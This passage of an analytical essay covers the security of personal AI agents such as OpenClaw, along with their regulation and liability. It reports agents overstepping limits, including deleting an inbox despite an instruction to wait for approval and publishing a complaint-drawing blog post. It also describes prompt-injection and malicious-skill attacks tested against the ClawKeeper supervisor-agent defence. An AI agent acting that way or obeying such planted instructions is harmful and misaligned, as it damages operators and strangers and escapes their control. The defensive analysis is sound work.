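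Mowshowitz was right that people would build agents regardless. Models and coding agents also improved in public over those three years, so no company or hobbyist suddenly introduced the world to highly capable agents. Personal agents spread much more abruptly. OpenClaw passed 100,000 GitHub stars about two months after its first line of code was written.

Framework authors also seem to have learned little about permissions from the early practice. AutoGPT asked for approval by default, while OpenClaw does not, even though it uses far stronger models and has access to people's real mailboxes. This is a problem for the overhang argument, because weak agents are safe to learn from, but people may not learn about danger from them. The agents of 2023 were too incompetent to hurt anyone, so people mostly learned that agents were incompetent.

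### What followed OpenClaw's failures

The failures of 2026 had more effect, because people lost passwords and email. ClawHub began scanning skills, and NanoClaw and NemoClaw offered operators more isolation. OpenAI used a tool called Codex Security to harden OpenClaw's code. Microsoft contributed a check that an organisation can use to verify whether its OpenClaw installation meets its own security rules and to show auditors the result. The OpenClaw Foundation lists posts by Steinberger about how the project got safer "in public" and about a rough week around two April releases and the changes that followed. Researchers also got a widely used program that they could take apart and test without asking a company's permission, which is why Wang, Tu and colleagues could run their attacks on a real installation.

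Much of this would not have happened so soon if a company had kept a similar agent in its laboratory, which is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's side.

People adopted the software faster than its safety problems were fixed. The first rush of users came at the end of January. ClawHub began scanning skills only after malicious ones had appeared in its directory, and Microsoft announced its check in June. Version 2.0 made the guided set-up safer at the end of August but still left the sandbox off. By then, most people who have tried the software had probably already installed it.

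Organisations adopted agents more slowly, which gave them more time to prepare. Many IT departments banned persistent agents, and Microsoft tested ClawPilot on its own employees before it offered Scout to a few customers. Most of the people who used agents before defences were ready were private operators, who also had the least help.

### ClawKeeper

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more ambitious defences, which has three layers. The first is a set of safety rules written as a skill. It requires few resources, but it works only if the model follows the rules, and an attacker can tell the agent to delete it. The second is a plug-in made of ordinary code that checks for unsafe settings, records what the agent does, and keeps digital fingerprints of files such as SOUL.md to detect changes. It can catch only the patterns its programmers thought of.

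The third layer, the Watcher, is a second OpenClaw agent dedicated to supervising the first. It receives the first agent's messages and tool calls as they happen, and when it detects something dangerous, it makes the first agent pause and ask the operator. Because the Watcher runs separately, a hijacked agent cannot simply uninstall it.

The researchers tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories. In one attack, a chat message contained a hidden instruction to send out a private key. In another, a skill called productivity-boost secretly uploaded whatever the user had copied. Every test ran on OpenClaw with the Chinese model GLM-5, and two people judged each result. ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks, with a rate of 85 to 90 per cent in every category. Seven rival tools stopped between 45 and 70 per cent in the categories they covered, and none covered more than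 three.

These results show that combining several defences stops more kinds of attack than any of the rival tools did alone. They are much weaker evidence of how safe an operator would be. Liu and colleagues both designed the defence and put together the attacks, so the two probably fit each other unusually well. Each category also had only 20 cases. A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent, and in the closest category the defence beat the best rival by three cases.

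The main comparison does not include OpenClaw without a defence, so there is no way to tell how many of the 123 attacks GLM-5 would have refused by itself. It also includes only attacks, so it does not measure how often the Watcher interrupts harmless jobs. This matters to operators because people who get many needless questions stop reading them. In a further test, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90 to 95 per cent as it worked through 100 new attacks, but real attackers can also learn from their failures.

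Running the Watcher on the operator's computer takes roughly as much computing as running a second agent. Running it in the cloud avoids this load, but the cloud Watcher receives the contents of the agent's sessions, which may include private email. Operators have to install the Watcher, so it will mostly protect people who were already careful.

Steinberger uses a similar arrangement, but only at work. He told trend that each of his agents there has a guardian, a second agent to which it must justify actions such as sending a file. At home he gives his agents a great deal of freedom, although he knows the risks well. This suggests that he is more careful about risks to his employer than about risks to himself.

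In October he recommended such pairs of agents to others, and said they "greatly increase my trust that I just can let the agent rip", according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. This trust can cancel out the added safety if it leads operators to give agents more unattended work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guardian stops seven of every eight harmful actions. If the operator then lets the agent do ten times as much unattended work of the same kind, expected harm rises by a quarter.

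### Telling a warning from a habit

An accident is a useful warning if it changes what someone does, preferably someone who can change it for many others. Koi's count of malicious skills was useful because it helped lead to a directory that scans its uploads. Summer Yue's deleted inbox would be useful too if frameworks now stored instructions such as "wait for my approval" where a summary could not erase them, or required separate permission to delete email. If people only learn the story, it has mostly taught them that agents sometimes delete email and that the harm is tolerable.

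In 2023, Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would say in advance which event would make them worry. He took up a suggestion by the programmer Amjad Masad that the ultimate test of an agent was whether it could make money by itself. An event that crosses a threshold set beforehand is harder to explain away. Without a threshold, people can get used to a long series of accidents, each of which looks only slightly worse than the last.

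Operators may give agents more permissions because the agents have proved reliable or because the operators have become less wary of the risks. Experienced users of Claude Code let it approve its own actions about twice as often as beginners did, which could reflect justified trust or fading attention. Telling these apart requires measuring failures on the same tasks over time. Researchers could repeat Wang, Tu and colleagues' test every year on a default installation, with the models that operators use. Giving agents more freedom would make some sense if they took the harmful action less and less often. If the rate stayed flat while operators gave them access to more accounts, the operators would have got used to the danger.

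404 Media reported in *Microsoft Wants to Make People Addicted to Scout, Its New AI Assistant* that an internal Microsoft strategy document proposed to "make people addicted" to Scout before adding more functions. Nadella distanced himself from the plan, and 404 Media replied that the document named Shahine and Werner as its authors. It also included a note saying that they had written it with an AI's help and checked every sentence. The phrase may just be careless office talk about a popular product. But people who have spent months with an agent that asks before every change will feel comfortable with it, and Microsoft could take that comfort as permission to let Scout act alone. How often users refused or reversed Scout's proposals would be a much better basis for that decision.

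## What law, platforms and official bans can reach

Liability makes people careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, so it works badly on people who cannot pay or cannot be found. If Scout deletes a customer's files, the customer can sue Microsoft, which is easy to find and can pay damages. Someone harmed by a hobbyist's agent may find nobody to sue, or may win in court and collect very little.

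### Operators who cannot pay or cannot be found

A person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages a court might award against them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did only $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. So they take too little care, and they take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

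Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm to a stranger. Its operator could halve that chance with safer settings, at a cost of $500 in time and lost convenience. The settings would prevent an average of $1,000 of harm a year, so they are worth having. But an operator who has only $30,000 to pay damages would save just $300 a year in expected damages, and so has no selfish reason to use them. The incentive shrinks further if the victim has only a one in four chance of identifying the operator.

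| Operator | Yearly saving in expected damages | Worth $500 to the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Has $100,000, always identified | $1,000 | Yes |
| Has $30,000, always identified | $300 | No |
| Has $100,000, identified one time in four | $250 | No |
| Has $30,000, identified one time in four | $75 | No |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish between injurers who cannot pay damages and those who escape liability. A lack of money caps the damages an injurer can pay, while a chance of escaping reduces expected damages by the same proportion whatever their size. Most of the known harm from hobbyists' agents has been small, and many operators could pay for a $5,000 accident in full. Anonymity is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to recovering damages for accidents of that size than operators' lack of money.

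Identifying an operator also costs money. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to order GitHub to disclose the account's details. GitHub may have only an email address, in which case the victim needs another order for the email provider, which may be abroad. If the search costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in four, a victim pursuing an operator with $30,000 can expect to recover $7,500 on average, so the search isn't worth its cost. If MJ Rathbun's operator paid for accounts with model providers, those companies may have payment records that a court could order them to disclose.

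The table's figures are based on strict liability, which makes operators pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, careful operators pay no damages. An operator with $30,000 who is always identified would then spend $500 on care to avoid $600 in expected damages. For this reason, Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence.

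Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan answer that a careless person can avoid paying for harm by showing that it would have happened anyway. In the example, half of the harm would have happened anyway. If courts could tell which half, the operator's expected damages would fall to $300, and the incentive to take care would disappear again. It is also unclear what a court would count as proper care when OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default.

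### Substitutes for the missing money

Shavell considered several remedies, and none fits hobbyists well. Under compulsory insurance, a careless operator would pay a premium of about $2,000 a year, equal to the expected harm. Someone who values their agent at $800 a year would then give it up. Without insurance they would keep it, because they face only $600 in expected damages. But insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can check what they do. Otherwise an insured operator may take even less care, since their savings are no longer at stake. An insurer could ask for proof that the sandbox is on, but the operator could turn it off the next day. There is also no register of agents, as there is for cars, that could be used to check who is insured.

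A government could instead require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets, as Shavell (2005) analysed. This would exclude a student who could pay the $2,000 of expected harm each year but doesn't have $100,000 for the worst case. The threat of prison can also deter people without money, though the police still have to find them. Prison is more suitable for thieves who upload malicious skills than for somebody who chose careless settings.

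Another of Shavell's remedies is to hold liable a second party that has money and some control over the risk. European law does something similar with companies that build products on free software.

### What European law asks of a private operator

Three EU laws matter most here.

| Law | Main purpose | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Sets duties for suppliers and professional users of AI, according to risk | In stages, with high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
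| Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Requires secure design, updates and reports of exploited flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

The AI Act's duties for users do not apply to a person who runs an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as the man whose agent told his brother which iPad to buy. A freelancer who lets the same agent answer clients is not exempt, but the Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Losing the exemption would make little noticeable difference to most people who use an agent to sort their work email.

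The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to those who make and supply products. A stranger harmed by an agent cannot use it against a person who only ran the software. The stranger has to rely on national rules that the directive leaves in place, which usually require proof that the operator was at fault.

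Operators can claim under the directive, but only for certain losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction of data. If a defective agent erased somebody's family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup existed. It would not cover the loss of a mailbox used partly for work. It also does not cover privacy violations or purely financial losses by themselves, which excludes much of the harm malicious skills have done to operators. Scott Shambaugh's complaint about the blog post would fall under defamation law.

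### Unpaid authors

The AI Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, one of four open-source exemptions listed in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, banned practices, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must make clear they are not human. EOLE, a European forum on open-source law, noted in 2024 that the meaning of a "free and open-source AI system" was still uncertain. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers OpenClaw, because its code is open but the model it runs may be closed.

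A transparency duty would have helped Shambaugh very little, since MJ Rathbun's website already identified it as an agent.

Under the directive, product liability does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading code to a public repository does not by itself make it commercial. It becomes commercial if the supplier charges for it or requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility.

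The Cyber Resilience Act draws a similar line. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on it on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the people who publish open-source software and control its releases are responsible for it, while programmers who only contribute code are not. An individual who publishes a free version is outside the Act even if they also sell a paid one, and a donation link does not normally turn a free project into a business.

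In January 2026, Peter Steinberger was paying for OpenClaw himself and giving it away. If these laws had applied then, they would probably have required nothing of him, although his choice of default settings affected more people than almost any company's.

### The foundation

OpenClaw's legal position may have changed when it moved from one man to a foundation. The Cyber Resilience Act has a category for open-source software stewards, which the European Commission describes as legal persons that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. The OpenClaw Foundation appears to fit, since it employs full-time staff and companies such as Microsoft build products on its code.

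A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw in early versions of OpenClaw that let an attacker take over an installation after its operator clicked a single malicious link. A steward that learned that attackers were exploiting such a flaw would have to report it.

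These duties are light, and authorities cannot fine a steward for neglecting them. Nor do the duties specifically require the foundation to turn on the sandbox or make the agent ask its operator before sending email.

The foundation would face much stricter rules if it charged for OpenClaw Enterprise. Under the Commission's guidance, an organisation that sells one version and gives away another is the manufacturer of the paid version and the steward of the free one. A manufacturer has to assess the product's risks, and according to Orrick it may not accept weaker security because of cost or its own appetite for risk. It must also normally handle security flaws for at least five years. Thousands of people could therefore run similar code in the free version without any of these guarantees.

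### Companies that build on free code

A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the free code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. If Xiaomi or LG sold its OpenClaw-based agent in the EU, an injured customer would not have to show which programmer made the mistake. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires such companies to check the free components they use, as Orrick explains.

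Warnings would protect these companies less than they protect volunteers. Under the European Union's directive, the test is how much safety the public may expect, so a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. A notice that a bad prompt can trick the agent would not excuse a setting that the company could easily have made safer. The company could argue that nobody can reasonably expect complete protection from prompt injection, which no developer has solved, but it could hardly claim that the danger was unknown.

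The directive also helps customers prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could matter a lot with agents, because a customer's only evidence may be a deleted folder and a confusing log.

The Product Liability Directive covers software that runs in the cloud, while the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves out software that customers only use remotely. A company that rents out a ready-made OpenClaw agent might therefore be liable for damage the agent causes without having to meet the Act's security requirements.

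Small companies can be judgment-proof too. If a start-up has gone bankrupt, the directive allows member states to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would help the victims but would not make other start-ups more careful.

### Frontier laws and model providers

American states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois SB 315 also uses size thresholds. A single graphics processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach California's threshold. A framework author trains no model, and an operator who strips the guardrails from an open-weight model uses a tiny fraction of that computing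 power.

The laws can still affect hobbyists through their model providers. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. If this leads a provider to make its model safer, every framework that uses the model benefits. But California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A provider could therefore comply fully and still sell a model that causes smaller harms, such as refunding every customer of a small shop without asking.

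An American state may struggle to enforce its rules against some makers of open-weight models, such as StepFun and DeepSeek, the Chinese companies whose models handled most of OpenClaw's leading traffic on OpenRouter. A revenue threshold can also miss a developer that trains a large model but earns little from it. The EU AI Act, as reproduced by Interoperable Europe, an EU website, exempts makers of open-weight models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

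### China's restrictions and subsidies

The clearest official restrictions on OpenClaw came from China, where demand was also very high. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted government agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using it because they feared data leaks and unauthorised deletions and objected to its energy use. According to Zheng and colleagues, China's national computer emergency team also issued a security alert.

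In the same month, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres offered subsidies and other support to build an industry around OpenClaw. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the state bears much of the damage if a clerk's agent leaks tax records, whereas private operators and their contacts bear most of the losses when a private agent goes wrong. A city that attracts start-ups also gains jobs and tax revenue.

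A workplace ban also avoids the problems that make hobbyists hard to sue. A bank owns its computers, knows its employees and can dismiss them, so it does not need to identify an anonymous operator or collect damages. The same is true of the private companies whose IT departments ban persistent agents. These bans are weakest where work and private life mix, for example if an employee forwards work messages to an agent at home. No public data show how well China's restrictions worked. By April, Chinese programmers were charging people to remove OpenClaw, but either disappointment with the software or fear of the rules could explain that.

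### Guidance from Australia and its allies

Australia's cyber security agency issued joint guidance with allied agencies later in the spring. Zheng and colleagues report that it classified autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for 2026. The guidance is not binding, and an operator who ignored the installation warnings will probably not read a government document. But a security manager can cite it when a colleague demands an agent with access to everything. A judge deciding whether an operator was negligent may also consider official advice about ordinary precautions.

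Most people at home need shorter guidance. Zheng and colleagues argue that security research mostly addresses experts, although non-technical users need the most help. They turned their advice into seven steps and a skill that applies many of the settings automatically. People still have to find the skill and trust it enough to install it.

### Code hosts and skill directories

Platforms can close an account within hours, without winning a lawsuit or learning the operator's name. Losing the account may hurt even an operator who has no money. How much a closure achieves depends on what the platform controls.

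GitHub could remove OpenClaw's code, but people have already made tens of thousands of copies. Removing a misbehaving agent's account is much more practical. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts only if a human accepts responsibility for what they do. GitHub could therefore suspend an account like MJ Rathbun's without finding its operator, who would have to start again under a new name. Matplotlib's rule against agents works in a similar way, but only within its own project.

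Package stores such as npm have more control, because many computers download from them automatically. Zheng and colleagues describe a weakest-link failure in early 2026, when an attacker stole the publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and released a version that installed a remote-control program. That version reached computers running OpenClaw. A store can withdraw such a version for everybody at once and require stronger logins from maintainers of popular packages.

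European law puts little pressure on these hosts. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting software in open repositories does not count as placing it on the market, according to a passage quoted in OSADL's *Does Open Source software fall under the requirements of the CRA?* (2026). The European Parliament says in its summary of the Product Liability Directive that online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them. But this rule applies only under certain conditions, and only to platforms where consumers make contracts with traders. A directory of free skills from strangers would usually fall outside it.

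It is also unclear whether the directive treats skills as products, because it counts software as a product but excludes information. Many skills consist of ordinary English sentences that an agent can follow like a program and a person can read like a recipe, so a court could reasonably classify them as either software or information.

Besides scanning uploads, ClawHub could take a deposit from new publishers and keep it if a skill proved malicious. Attackers using disposable names would then have something to lose, and those who upload hundreds of skills would need hundreds of deposits. This is a small version of Shavell's minimum-assets rule and, like that rule, would turn away some honest beginners. Returning the deposit after a few months without complaints would reduce this problem.

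### Cloud, messaging and payment services

Cloud companies are well placed to deal with exposed instances because they can scan their own addresses and usually know who pays for each server. They can warn the customer or disconnect the machine, but they cannot do this for a Mac mini in someone's home. A court could also ask a cloud company for the customer's name, which would make anonymity less of an obstacle for victims.

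Messaging services differ in what they can take away from an agent's operator. Telegram gives each bot its own access token and can cancel it without affecting the operator's personal account. OpenClaw usually connects to WhatsApp as an extra device on an existing account. If WhatsApp closed it, the operator could lose the account that family and friends use to reach them. That risk gives operators a strong reason to follow WhatsApp's rules, but the penalty is harsh if WhatsApp closes an account by mistake. In either case, the operator can move the agent to another messaging service.

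Payment companies can stop some losses without knowing that an agent is involved. European banks must ask customers to confirm many online payments, usually on their phones, although small payments are often exempt. An agent with a stolen or saved card number would have to wait for that confirmation. This fails if the bank sends a code by text message and the agent can read the operator's texts. A prepaid card with a low limit is more reliable, because even a hijacked agent can spend only what is on it.

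None of these services sees everything an agent does. In the dental appointment example, Telegram would see a harmless report to the operator, and a bank would see nothing. Services can best prevent recognisable harms that pass through them, such as a suspicious payment or a known malicious package. They are much less useful against an ordinary email that its sender never approved.

### Who should carry the duties

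Programmers have long objected that legal duties would end useful projects. When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, they feared that just publishing code could bring legal obligations and fines. OpenForum Europe (2023), a group that promotes open technology, welcomed the final text because it exempted free software that its makers do not monetise. The text also clarified that the way a project's development is funded does not determine whether the project is commercial.

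The judgment-proof problem strengthens this objection. Steinberger was publicly known and had money from selling a company, so the threat of damages might well have stopped him from publishing OpenClaw. An anonymous author with no savings would have had much less to fear. Strict liability for volunteers could therefore drive away the authors whom users can contact while anonymous ones keep publishing. Some projects might also move to places where nobody reviews the code or publishes honest warnings. There is no good evidence on how many authors would react this way, but the risk is serious enough to count against heavy duties for unpaid individuals.

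The law can instead place duties on companies that sell products built on the code. These companies have money, can test their products, and can refuse to ship them. They also have reason to repair the shared code, as Tencent's maintainers do for OpenClaw. Those repairs also reach people who use the free version.

This works less well for default settings. Microsoft made Scout safer without OpenClaw having to change its own defaults, so operators who download OpenClaw directly get no benefit.

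A modest duty on stewards such as the OpenClaw Foundation could help operators. The EU could require stewards to ship agent frameworks with the sandbox on and a prompt before the agent sends a message or deletes anything. This would burden a funded organisation rather than a volunteer. Anyone could still change the settings or publish a fork with looser ones, and people who dislike prompts would do so. But many operators never change a default, and they would get a sandbox without having to understand what one is.
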